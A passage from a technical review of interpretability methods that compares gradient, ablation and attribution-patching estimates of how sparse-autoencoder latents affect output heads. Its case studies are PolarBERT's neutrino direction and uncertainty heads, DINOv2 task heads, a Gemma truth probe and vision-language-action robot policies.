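$M$ weights each input by its squared sensitivity, so a few very sensitive inputs can determine the result. Suppose that on 10 of 100 inputs a head has squared sensitivity 100, all along $v$. On the other 90 it has squared sensitivity 0.01, all along a perpendicular direction $u$. The share along $v$ is

$$\frac{10 \times 100}{10 \times 100 + 90 \times 0.01} = 99.9\%$$

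yet $v$ describes a tenth of the inputs. On the other 90, a small step along $v$ does nothing.

Comparing data splits would not reveal this, because two splits with the same mixture of inputs will give estimates of $v$ separated by only a small angle. PolarBERT's direction head has an axis like this. It is stable between splits and dominates the total, but it captures almost none of a typical event's own sensitivity.

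The remedy is to compute the share separately for each input,

$$r_i(v) = \frac{\|J_i v\|^2}{\|J_i\|_F^2}$$

where $\|J_i\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$, and to report how it varies. In the example its mean is 10% and its median is 0. These per-input shares have their own weakness, because they count an input on which the head hardly responds to anything as much as one on which it responds strongly. The output moves by 10 per unit step on the ten sensitive inputs and by 0.1 on the others. $M$ is the better guide to where large changes in the predictions come from, while the per-input shares show how many inputs an axis describes.

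The quantity $f_j^\top M f_j$ can also be misleading because it averages the head's sensitivity to a latent's direction over all inputs, including those where the latent is off. If a latent points along $v$ but fires only on the 90 insensitive inputs, this quantity is 10, although removing the latent has no first-order effect on any input. Averaging $z_{ij}^2\|J_i f_j\|^2$ avoids this error because each term combines the latent's value with the head's sensitivity on the same input.

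### Where the gradient and the ablation disagree

For a nonlinear head, the Jacobian gives the slope at one point, while ablation compares two points that may be far apart. The earlier two-latent example, with $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, $z = (2, 1)$ and so $h = (2.6, 0.8)$, shows how the two can disagree. The table shows three heads that depend only on $h_1$. Each cell gives the change predicted by the gradient, then the actual change.

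| Head | Output | Latent 1 removed | Latent 2 removed | Both removed | Latent 2 raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(h_1, 1)$ | 1 | 0; −0.4 | 0; 0 | 0; −1 | 0; 0 |
| $\max(0, h_1 - 3)$ | 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; +0.2 |
| $\lvert h_1 - 1.6\rvert$ | 1 | −2; 0 | −0.6; −0.6 | −2.6; +0.6 | +0.6; +0.6 |

The head $\min(h_1, 1)$ is saturated because $h_1$ is well above 1, so small changes in $h_1$ don't change the output and the gradient is 0. Removing latent 1 lowers $h_1$ to 0.6, and the output falls by 0.4. Latent 2 seems to have no effect by either method, since its gradient is 0 and removing it alone doesn't change the output. But if latent 1 has already been removed, removing latent 2 lowers the output from 0.6 to 0. The joint effect is therefore −1, while the separate effects sum to only −0.4, and we can detect this difference only by removing both latents together.

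On this input, $h_1$ is below the threshold of the head $\max(0, h_1 - 3)$, so the gradient is 0. Removal only moves $h_1$ further below the threshold. Setting latent 2 to a value of 2 raises $h_1$ to 3.2 and the output to 0.2. Someone who tested only gradients and removals on this input would wrongly conclude that the head ignores both latents.

With $|h_1 - 1.6|$, ablation misses the effect, while the gradient correctly shows that the head responds to latent 1. Removing the latent moves $h_1$ from 1.0 above the turning point to 1.0 below it, so the output is unchanged. A dose-response curve would reveal the effect, since halving the latent takes the output to 0. The gradient is also wrong when both latents are removed, because it predicts a large fall but the output rises.

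Real heads are often smooth, so their gradients are seldom exactly 0, but they can be close to it. Consider a classifier that gives a class a probability of 0.99, and a latent that contributes 6 units to that class's logit. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, so the gradient predicts that removing the latent will lower the probability by about 0.06, to 0.93. In a two-class model, the probability would fall to about 0.20. Measuring the change in the logit instead avoids this problem if the head is linear up to the logit.

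The gradient of a head's error can also miss an effect. If the error is lowest at a latent's natural strength, a smooth dose-response curve is flat there, so the gradient is zero. One dense PolarBERT latent has a curve of roughly this shape for the direction head.

So neither a zero gradient nor a removal that has no effect shows that a latent is inert for a head. Ruling out the cases in the table requires dose-response, writing and joint-removal tests. A clearly nonzero gradient shows that the head responds to small changes along the latent's direction on that input, but it doesn't show what removing the latent would do.

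### Cheap estimates of ablation

Researchers often use gradients when ablations would take too much compute. Testing an early latent exactly in a large language model requires rerunning all the later layers for each latent and input. *Attribution patching* replaces these runs with the first-order estimate. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) applies it to SAE latents. When the replacement values come from a second input, two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all the latents. If the replacement values are zero and the measured score is a head's output, the paper's formula becomes $-z_j J f_j$.

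For a head with one output, the next term of the Taylor expansion shows how fast the error grows:

$$g(h - z_j f_j) - g(h) = -z_j J f_j + \tfrac{1}{2} z_j^2\, f_j^\top H f_j + \dots$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling a latent's value doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples its leading error. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add the second-order term to correct the estimate. The correction works for smooth curvature but not for the saturated head above, because its second derivative at $h$ is also 0.

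*Integrated gradients* handle that case by averaging the slope along the whole path from the original value to the replacement. For removal of one latent, the formula is exact if the head is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere:

$$g(h - z_j f_j) - g(h) = -z_j \int_0^1 J(h - t z_j f_j)\, f_j\, dt$$

In practice, one samples the slope at several points along the path. When latent 1 is removed from the saturated head, $h_1$ falls from 2.6 to 0.6. The slope is 0 for the first four fifths of the path and 1 for the last fifth, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated effect is $-2 \times 0.2 = -0.4$, which is correct.

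Shrinking all the latents together takes less compute, since one path gives all their contributions, but it measures something different from shrinking each latent separately. For the saturated head, the joint path assigns −0.77 to latent 1 and −0.23 to latent 2. These add up to the joint effect of −1, but neither equals the effect of removing that latent alone. A report that uses integrated gradients should therefore specify whether the latents were moved separately or together.

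The reported accuracy of attribution patching varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that its estimates for connections between model components fit the exact effects weakly ($R^2$ = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should be. *AtP* (2024) identified two causes of missed effects: saturated attention, and positive and negative effects that cancel. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and true effects for the five components with the largest true effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

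The estimates have been more accurate for SAE latents, probably because removing one latent is a smaller change than replacing an attention head's whole output. Marks and colleagues found them generally accurate for latents in the small language model Pythia-70M, except in the earliest parts of the model, where they were too small. Integrated gradients with ten sample points improved them considerably. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents in each of two layers and found correlations of 0.9996 and 0.9999 between the estimated and exact effects. However, these results come from one task in one small model, and an error that shrank every estimate by the same factor wouldn't lower the correlations.

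A second-order correction reduced Zhang and Wang's error in thirteen of the fourteen combinations. In the other, it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps, each with its own correction, reduced the error to 18%.

Averaging over more inputs may not remove the error in gradient-based estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show that a component tends to have similar errors on different prompts, usually with the same sign. In an illustration with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. They measured effects exactly on some prompts, calculated each component's average error and used it to correct estimates on other prompts. This cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual-recall task. They tested the method on attention heads and neurons, so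 its value for SAE latents is unknown.

Recurring errors make output heads harder to compare, because two heads can have different curvature and therefore different biases at the same latent. If one head is often saturated, attribution patching will underestimate the latent's effect on it, so the latent may look specific to the other head even when it affects both.

When the SAE sits at the heads' input, there is little need to rely on gradient estimates, because exact ablation is fast. PolarBERT's uncertainty head has about 33,000 weights, so removing each of the 1,024 latents in turn on all 20,000 held-out events would take about $7 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications, or a matter of seconds on a modern GPU. Gradient estimates are more useful for choosing which latents early in a large trunk to test exactly. Even then, the candidates should include some latents with small estimates, because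 a saturated response can have a small gradient even when ablation has a large effect.

### Other uses of the Jacobian

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measure how latents affect other latents across a component of a language model, rather than whether they affect an output head. They train SAEs on both the component's input and its output, and make the Jacobian between the two sets of latents sparse, so that each output latent depends on few input latents. The resulting Jacobians were sparser in trained language models than in versions with random weights, which suggests that training produces some of this structure.

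The "J-space" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is closer to a head's sensitivity axes. For each layer $\ell$, the method averages the derivatives of the final-layer representation with respect to that layer's representation, over many positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

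Here $t$ is the position where the representation changes, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per word in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights.

Unlike $M$, which squares the derivatives, this average keeps their signs, so opposite effects in different contexts can cancel. Keeping the signs suits the method's purpose of finding directions that tend to make the model output a word whatever the context. But because of the cancellation, a small average would be poor evidence that an output is insensitive to a direction.

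The same work also reports interventions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experimenters asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then used each part to swap the chosen item for another. They scaled both edits to the same size. The J-space part held only about 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, but swapping along it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The J-space part has some built-in advantage, because the method chooses J-space directions for their effect on words. Still, the result shows that a direction's share of the variance can be a poor guide to its effect on an output.

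## Can the same latent affect one head and leave another unchanged?

PolarBERT provides the clearest evidence that a latent can affect one head and leave another unchanged. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed the bright-clean latent from the summaries of neutrino events and ran both heads on the edited summaries. The uncertainty head's predictions changed substantially, while the direction head's accuracy hardly changed. However, the two heads had to pass different tests, even though they received the same edits.

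### From light pulses to two predictions

IceCube has 5,160 light sensors spread through a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. A neutrino that interacts in or near the ice produces charged particles, which emit faint light, and the sensors record that light as pulses. PolarBERT takes up to 127 pulses per event, each with its arrival time, charge (a measure of the amount of light), sensor identity and an auxiliary flag. A pulse is auxiliary if no neighbouring sensor on the same cable recorded a signal within a microsecond (Bukhari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023, *IceCube*).

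Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy (2024) introduced the model in *PolarBERT*. They first trained it without labels to predict the identities of hidden sensors and the total charge of the event, then fine-tuned it on simulated events, whose true directions are known. Their slides, *PolarBERT, a foundation model for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2025), describe the direction head as a multilayer, and therefore nonlinear, network on top of the summary vector.

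Predicting the direction is hard because many events leave few pulses. A random guess would be wrong by 90° on average. In a public competition on the same simulated data, the winning entry had a mean error of 55° (0.960 radians), and PolarBERT came within 1.4° of that. The version of PolarBERT that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues studied had a mean error of 59°.

The uncertainty head has one hidden layer of 128 units. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the true errors. Given one event from the best-reconstructed quarter and one from the worst, it ranked them correctly 92.5% of the time. A classifier that used only the pulse count, total charge, zenith angle and two measures of auxiliary activity did so 78.7% of the time.

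### How the latents got their names

The experiment split a million simulated events into five non-overlapping sets: 75% for training the SAE, 10% for choosing its settings, 7% for looking for latents that matched physical concepts, 6% for confirming those matches, and 2% for interventions. The settings were chosen using only measures of reconstruction and sparsity, so the dictionary was not selected for containing a brightness latent.

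A latent had to pass two stages before any intervention. In the association stage, it had to separate discovery events with the concept from contrasting events with an AUROC of at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The bright-clean latent reached an AUROC of 0.91. In the selectivity stage, the association had to hold after matching on the confounders. The researchers then checked the same latent on new events without repeating the selection.

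Requiring selectivity ruled out some promising candidates. At the top of one rejected latent's range, clean events were 15 times as common as in the whole sample, about the same enrichment as for the bright-clean latent. But after matching, the rejected latent's AUROC was 0.51, close to chance.

Few of the 1,024 latents passed. In the intervention set, the bright-clean latent activated most on a compact burst, with 391 photoelectrons (the unit of detected charge) on 12 sensors along three cables. Even among clean events, the latent separates bright from dim ones (AUROC 0.82), so it doesn't measure cleanliness alone. A second clean latent had an AUROC of only 0.69, but the researchers kept it as a secondary case because it survived the matching.

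The auxiliary latent is active on scattered, isolated pulses. Its most extreme event had sparse activity across 30 cables. It separates auxiliary-dominated events from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.84, but it had fewer selectivity checks than the bright-clean latent. Matching events on the number of non-auxiliary pulses left no usable pairs, because that number almost determines which group an event belongs to.

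Auxiliary-dominated events are also dimmer on average, so these latents lie towards opposite ends of a single scale from bright and clean to dim and noisy. Many other latents vary weakly along the same scale. The researchers grouped latents by how their average activity changed across ten bins of auxiliary fraction. The "clean family" contains the 194 latents whose activity falls most consistently as the auxiliary fraction rises, and the "auxiliary family" contains the 135 whose activity rises most consistently. The "clean core" is the five clean-family latents that fire on at least 5% of events.

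Changing the input events further supported the latents' names. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses raised the auxiliary latent and lowered the bright-clean one. Deleting pulses at random also lowered the bright-clean latent.

The name of the "brightness-support" latent describes it less accurately. The latent is dense, firing on about 41% of events. Its average activity rises strongly with total charge, but its activity on a single event barely indicates how bright that event is. It separated the brightest fifth of events from the dimmest with an AUROC of 0.53. Its most extreme event had 129 photoelectrons, below the 160 that the study requires of a bright event. The latent failed the selectivity stage, but the researchers tested it anyway.

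### Two rules for calling a latent causal

The third stage was intervention, and here the rules differed between the heads. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues fixed them before looking at the results.

| | Direction head | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Change in the angle between prediction and truth | Change in the predicted log error |
| Minimum effect | A rise of 0.05° on events with the concept | A change of 0.02 |
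| Comparison with 20 matched controls | At least 2 standard deviations above their mean | At least 2 standard deviations from their mean, in the expected direction if there is one |
| Selectivity of the effect | The gap between events with the concept and contrasting events must also exceed the controls' gap by 2 standard deviations | Not required |

Each control was the same intervention on other latents with similar firing rates. The controls for sets of latents were other sets with a similar mix of firing rates.

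### What removing latents did to each head

| Latents removed | Number | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error | Factor applied to 1 + predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | 1 | +0.034° | +0.31 | 1.36 |
| Both clean latents | 2 | +0.033° | +0.32 | 1.38 |
| Clean core | 5 | +0.018° | +0.37 | 1.45 |
| Clean family | 194 | −0.020° | +0.78 | 2.18 |
| Auxiliary latent | 1 | +0.004° | −0.059 | 0.94 |
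| Auxiliary family | 135 | −0.008° | −0.085 | 0.92 |

None of the changes in direction error reached the 0.05° minimum. Removing the bright-clean latent raised the error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for control latents. Removing all 194 latents in the clean family lowered the error slightly, so the single latent's small effect isn't due to other latents in the family carrying the same information.

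The depth latent gave a similar result. Removing it after the trunk's second block raised the direction error by only 0.006°.

The researchers also tried to steer the direction head by writing new latent values. Giving auxiliary-dominated events the bright-clean values of clean events changed the error by −0.012°. When they also zeroed the auxiliary latent, the error changed by −0.002°. Writing the auxiliary latent's value into clean events changed the error by +0.024°. The largest shift, 0.115°, came from swapping bright-clean values between bright and dim clean events. This is more than twice the minimum effect, but swapping the values of control latents produced a shift of about the same size, so it isn't evidence that the bright-clean latent matters.

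The uncertainty head responded strongly to the same removals. Removing the bright-clean latent multiplied one plus the predicted error by $e^{0.31} \approx 1.36$, which would raise a prediction of 10° to about 14°. Removing the whole clean family would raise the same 10° prediction to about 23°. An increase makes sense, since an event that no longer looks bright and clean should be harder to reconstruct.

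The head's dependence on the clean side is also spread across many latents. Removing the five core latents shifted the predicted log error by 0.37, while removing all 194 shifted it by 0.78, even though the other 189 each fire on fewer than 5% of events.

Removing auxiliary latents lowered the predicted error, as expected if those latents mark noisy events, but the effects were much smaller. A predicted error of 10° would fall to about 9.4° without the single auxiliary latent, or 9.1° without the whole family. The single-latent result is the least secure of the positive results, because the effect fell below the minimum in the other dictionaries that had a counterpart. The family's effect held in all four dictionaries.

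The bright-clean latent's effect is about 36% of mean replacement's (0.85), and the clean family's is about 92%. These percentages are rough because they divide signed averages by an absolute average, and the 92% doesn't mean that the clean family carries 92% of the information the head uses.

### The latent that matters to both heads

The direction head depends heavily on the brightness-support latent. Setting the latent to zero raised the direction error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim clean ones. Multiplying it by other factors, above or below 1, also raised the error, so the dose response is V-shaped with its minimum at the latent's natural value.

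Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't treat a larger value as "more brightness", and that the latent instead helps to keep the representation well formed. They may be right, but the V shape is weak evidence for this, because almost any latent that helps a head predict accurately should have a roughly V-shaped error curve. Suppose a latent carried directional information, and raising it steadily turned the prediction eastward. If the head were well trained, the error would still be lowest at the latent's natural value, because any other value would turn the prediction away from the truth.

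The uncertainty head's output changes in only one direction as the same latent grows. The two curves are not directly comparable, because one shows the change in the direction head's error and the other shows the change in the uncertainty head's output. A fair comparison would plot how far the predicted direction turns at each dose.

The result does show that the test can detect a large effect on the direction head. This latent changed the measure by more than 10°, compared with 0.034° for the bright-clean latent, so the small numbers in the table don't mean that the head is unresponsive to every latent. This latent also has a large effect on the uncertainty head, so the two heads don't use entirely separate sets of latents.

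### One sensitivity axis that describes few events and one that describes most

The leading sensitivity axes give a second view of the two heads, without using the SAE.

| | Direction head | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total sensitivity along the leading axis | 98% | 78% |
| Median share of a single event's sensitivity | 0% | 77% |
| Angle between the axes from two sets of events | 5.6° | 0.4° |

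The direction head looks simpler than the other head in the first row but more complex in the second. Its mean share per event is 14.9%, so a minority of very sensitive events dominates its total.

This may be partly because the direction head returns a vector of length one. If it computes a raw vector and rescales it, events with a very short raw vector will have very large derivatives, because a small change to that vector can change its direction a lot. A few such events could account for most of the 98%. The study doesn't test this explanation.

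In *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model*, a conference talk abstract, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini (2026) describe the direction head as relying on a single axis with no simple physical meaning. The median of 0% contradicts this for most events. The full paper instead describes the head's computation as distributed and specific to each event. Moving the summary along the head's sensitive directions changes the predicted direction, but the size and nature of the change vary from event to event.

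The uncertainty head's axis probably describes most events because the head is close to linear. A linear model predicted the error about as well as the researchers' network did.

No validated latent had a cosine above 0.15 with the direction head's axis, and a probe for total charge reached at most 0.1. The researchers treat this mismatch as a finding about what the direction head uses. But the uncertainty head responds strongly to the bright-clean latent, even though its axis doesn't match any single latent either (it is closest to a probe for angular error). The removal results are therefore better evidence of what a head uses than the cosines are.

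### Picking out the well-reconstructed events

Predicted errors are useful if they help physicists keep the events with reliable directions. The researchers ranked the 2% of events reserved for interventions by several scores, kept the best-ranked events under each score, and measured their median true error.

| Score used for ranking | Median error, best 20% kept | Median error, best 50% kept |
|---|---|---|
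| Total charge | 20.2° | 37.7° |
| Linear probe for high against low error | 3.4° | 11.1° |
| Uncertainty head | 3.2° | 11.2° |

With no selection, the median error is 51.3°. The uncertainty head does much better than total charge, the best single detector measurement at 20%.

The selection doesn't make any individual prediction more accurate. Some IceCube events are much easier to reconstruct than others. *Neural posterior estimation of the neutrino direction in IceCube* (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical resolution of 5° to 10° for compact showers of particles and less than 1° for long tracks that cross the whole detector. The 3.2° is a median over whatever mix of events the head ranked highest, so it isn't comparable with either figure.

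Total charge is also a weak baseline, because the charge score uses one number while the uncertainty head can combine 256. A selection based on several detector measurements would have been fairer, as would a model that predicts its own uncertainty along with the direction. Bukhari and colleagues describe one such model, which the competition's organisers provided as a starting point for entrants.

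The result also doesn't depend on the SAE. The linear probe, which uses the same summary but no latents, does almost as well at 20% and marginally better at 50%. The bright-clean latent is a poor ranking score because it is zero on most events and so can't rank them.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues argue that the interventions give a reason to trust the selection, because they show that the head's ranking depends on named physical features. The measurements don't quite establish this, because they give only the average change in predicted error, and a change that was the same for every event would leave the ranking as it was. Since the bright-clean latent is active on only some events, removing it probably does change the order. Ranking the events again without the latent and measuring how far the 3.2° rises would show how much the selection depends on it.

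The predicted errors are also only partly reliable as error bars. Small predicted errors are close to the true median errors, but those in the middle of the range are too low.

### How much of the contrast comes from the tests?

The study describes the two heads as giving opposite verdicts on the same latents. Three features of its design could exaggerate the contrast.

The first is that the two tests use different rules. Only the direction test requires an effect to be larger on events with the concept than on contrasting ones, so a latent that disturbed both groups equally would fail it but could pass the uncertainty test. The direction test also counts only increases in error. Neither difference affects the removal results in practice. Every removal in the table raised or lowered the direction error by less than 0.05°, so each would also have failed a simpler rule based on the size of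 the effect.

The second feature, measuring error for one head and output for the other, is more serious. The paper says that its writing interventions left the direction prediction unchanged, but its results show only that the average error was nearly unchanged.

Removing the bright-clean latent raised the measured error by 0.034°. We can use the earlier formula for turns unrelated to the truth to estimate how far the predictions could have moved. If the original error was 20°, the rise corresponds to turns of about 1.7°, or 3% of the 56.4° scale set by mean replacement. If the original error was 59°, the turns would be 3.6°, or about 6%. The same edit affected the uncertainty head by about 36% of that head's scale.

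This estimate isn't a strict limit, because larger turns could still leave the average error low if they improved some predictions by almost exactly as much as they harmed others. But that coincidence would have to recur across the six removals in the table. A real difference between the heads is much more likely, although "unchanged" is too strong a word for the direction predictions.

Without the summary, the direction head would give the same answer every time. If the true directions are spread evenly over the sky, that answer would be wrong by 90° on average, about 31° worse than the current mean error of 59°. The 0.034° change for the bright-clean latent is about 0.1% of that increase, so the latent contributes almost nothing to the head's average accuracy, though it may still affect individual predictions.

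The third feature is the choice of the second head. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained the uncertainty head because they expected it to need information about event quality, and they call its result a positive control. This strengthens the experiment in one respect, because an edit that has no effect on a head may have failed to remove anything important. Here both heads received the same edited summaries, and removing the clean family greatly changed the predicted errors. The edit therefore clearly altered information about event quality that a head can use, yet the direction head's accuracy didn't drop.

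But the researchers looked for a task that would depend on brightness and cleanliness, and found one, so we can't infer from their result how often two heads will differ. Two heads picked without that aim might rely on largely the same latents. The heads also differ in training as well as task, because the direction head was trained together with the trunk and the uncertainty head came later.

The bright-clean latent and related latents strongly affect predicted error but contribute almost nothing to the accuracy of predicted direction. This large difference between two heads with the same input doesn't depend on the exact thresholds. It supports a narrower claim than the one in the conference abstract, which says that the uncertainty head depends on precisely the quality and brightness concepts that the direction head ignores. The direction head may still use brightness, because that information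 could reach it through latents outside the clean family, including the support latent, whose removal damages the direction prediction more than any other single-latent edit the study reports.

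## Do heads in other kinds of model rely on different latents?

PolarBERT's two heads responded very differently to the same edits, but the researchers had chosen the second head because they expected a difference. Evidence from other models could show how common such differences are, although few studies measure how editing a set of latents affects two outputs. The table lists the main study designs, starting with those that can give the strongest evidence about differences between heads.

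| Design | Models | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate latents and measure two outputs | PolarBERT; Gemma 2 with a truth probe | Whether one edit affects the two outputs differently |
| Calculate each latent's contribution to several heads | DINOv2 | The same as ablation, if the heads are linear |
| Ablate or clamp latents and measure one output | Robot policies | Whether a latent affects that output, but nothing about other heads |
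| Correlate latents with inputs or labels | Chess and protein models | What a latent tracks, but not whether any head responds to it |

### Classification, segmentation and depth in DINOv2

DINOv2 turns an image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers each. Most of the vectors represent small patches of the image. Fel and colleagues described each vector with about eight active latents from a dictionary of 32,000. They compared linear heads for classification, segmentation and depth estimation by calculating how much each latent contributes to each head.

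The calculation works because the heads are linear. As shown earlier, a latent contributes its value multiplied by the alignment between its decoder direction and the head's weights. Averaging over inputs gives the latent's score for output $o$, which has the weight vector $w_o$:

$$s_j(o) = \mathbb{E}[z_j]\,(w_o \cdot f_j)$$

The average effect of zeroing latent $j$ is exactly $-s_j(o)$, so running the ablation is unnecessary. A latent's value is never negative and its alignment with the weights is fixed, so its contributions to a given output always have the same sign and can't cancel between inputs.

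The scores are exact for linear heads, but they have three limits. They leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. They also measure changes in the head's raw outputs, not its decisions, so a latent that adds the same amount to every class's logit can have large scores but will never change the predicted class. Finally, averaging gives higher scores to latents that fire often. With eight of 32,000 latents active at a time, a typical latent fires on only one vector in 4,000, so it can have a low score even if it determines the prediction on a few images.

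Fel and colleagues found that the three tasks draw on different subsets of the dictionary, and they describe the overlap as often minimal. Their main evidence is a map of the dictionary, coloured by each latent's contribution to each task. Classification draws on the largest share, followed by segmentation and then depth. They suggest that classification uses more latents because its head has a higher rank. The head has to separate the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it has many weight vectors, and more latents can align with at least one of them.

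The latents with the highest scores also respond to different things:

- **Classification.** For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three latents include one that Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. It fires all over the image except on the object, but only if the object is present. A heat map of this latent would suggest that the classifier relies on the background, although the latent stops firing when the object is masked.
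- **Segmentation.** All of the top 50 latents fire along the outlines of objects.
- **Depth.** Fel and colleagues edited images to remove particular cues, for instance by blurring away shadows, and grouped the latents by how their activity changed. They found three main groups, which respond to perspective lines, to shadows and to changes in fine texture. Some latents respond to a mixture of these cues.

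These image edits test what makes a latent fire, while the link between a latent and a head comes from the calculated scores. The task comparison doesn't rely on ablating latents and rerunning the heads. The calculation already gives the effect of ablation on raw outputs, but running the ablation could also have measured the loss of accuracy on each task.

The 100 most important latents for each task are also more similar to one another than randomly chosen latents are. Fel and colleagues see this as evidence that each task uses its own low-dimensional region of the representation. But latents selected for aligning with the same few weight vectors will tend to align with each other, so some similarity is inevitable. Comparing the top latents with latents selected for aligning with random weight vectors would show how much of the similarity comes from selection.

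The DINOv2 results support the claim that the heads differ in which latents matter most to them. Although the most important latents overlap little between heads, most latents probably affect all three heads at least slightly, because few decoder directions are likely to be exactly perpendicular to all of a head's weight vectors.

### A truth probe and the model's own answer

The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues attached to Gemma acts as a second head alongside the model's True/False answer. Removing probe-only latents mainly changed the probe's score, while removing shared latents mainly changed the answer.

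They had first ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents separately for the two outputs. For the probe, they ranked latents by the alignment between each decoder direction and the probe's weights. For the model, they ranked them by the average size of the answer's gradient with respect to each latent. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and the two top-200 lists shared 22, compared with 2.4. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.10.

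This suggests that the probe and the answer depend on largely different latents. But neither ranking accounts for how active a latent is, so a well-aligned latent that rarely fires can rank above one that contributes far more to the probe's score.

Tiwari and colleagues also made a list that does take activity into account. They trained a mask to keep the latents needed to reproduce the probe's score. Only 3 of the mask's top 16 latents were among the 16 most aligned with the probe. They then removed sets of 16 latents, with these average results over five runs:

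| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Steepest gradient on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The mask's 16 latents had the largest effect on both outputs. Removing the probe's entire direction from the representation flipped 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing these 16. Removing the latents with the steepest gradients flipped few answers, so the gradient ranking is a poor guide to which latents the answer depends on. The low overlap between the two rankings is therefore weak evidence that the probe and the model use different latents.

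The two outputs still respond differently. Removing latents high in both rankings flipped twice as many answers as removing those most aligned with the probe, but moved the probe's score only about a third as much. The size of the edit doesn't explain this, since removing the first group took away 5.7% of the representation's length on average, compared with 13.9% for the most aligned latents.

The difference in flipped answers was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing latents that ranked highly in both rankings then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents that ranked highly only for the probe and 1.0% for random latents.

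The probe is also an imperfect substitute for a second head. It takes layer 20's activations as direct input, whereas they pass through all the later layers before affecting Gemma's answer. Some of the difference may come from how those layers transform an edit. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one SAE, and every prompt instructed the model to deceive.

### Robot policies: many tasks, one output

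Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction as input, and output robot movements. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) zeroed single latents in two of these models, OpenVLA and π0.5, while the models controlled a simulated robot arm. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a separate network, called the action expert, that generates the movements.

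They selected latents in four ways and measured how much the success rate changed. Without edits, OpenVLA succeeded 68% of the time and π0.5 about 96%. The changes below are in percentage points, and the ranges for π0.5 cover four layers in each network.

| Latents selected for | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π0.5 backbone | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing activity at key moments, such as a grasp | −19.2 | −2.7 to −0.7 | −96.4 to −81.2 |
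| High activity around those moments | −4.2 | −2.2 to 0 | −96.4 to −96.2 |
| High activity throughout the task | −4.5 | −2.8 to −0.2 | −96.4 to −96.2 |
| Nothing (random active latents) | +0.7 | −1.0 to −0.3 | −23.4 to −0.7 |

Removing a single latent from the backbone had little effect, while removing one highly ranked latent from the action expert usually stopped the robot from completing any task. The backbone and the action expert both help produce the same output, so this is not a difference between heads.

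Jin and colleagues also tested whether latents were specific to tasks. For each model, they took 30 latents, each selected for a key moment in one task, and suppressed each latent in that task and in a different one. They zeroed the OpenVLA latents and reduced the π0.5 latents to 70% of their value. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the task used for selection and 17.3 points on the other task. In the π0.5 action expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. These results show no sign of a large task-specific effect, though the uncertainty intervals include differences of around 7 points.

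They suggest that many of these latents take part in movements that the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. This may help explain the contrast with DINOv2, where each task has its own head and the most important latents differ between tasks. The robot tasks all use one action output, but they are also more alike than classification and depth estimation, so the contrast doesn't show that separate heads make latents specialise.

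The action expert's collapse is weaker evidence about particular latents than it first appears, because the expert is also sensitive to many other edits. In a separate test at layer 17, Jin and colleagues reduced a selected latent to 60% of its value, and success fell from 99% to 77%. Moving the representation the same distance along a principal component lowered success to 79.5%, and moving it along the highest-ranked of 64 random directions lowered it to 89%. None of the corresponding edits had a clear effect on OpenVLA, although they were milder than the zeroing that had lowered its success by 19 points.

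Success rates can also miss real effects. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one action-expert latent by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, but all 30 attempts still succeeded. The average error of PolarBERT's direction head can miss real effects too.

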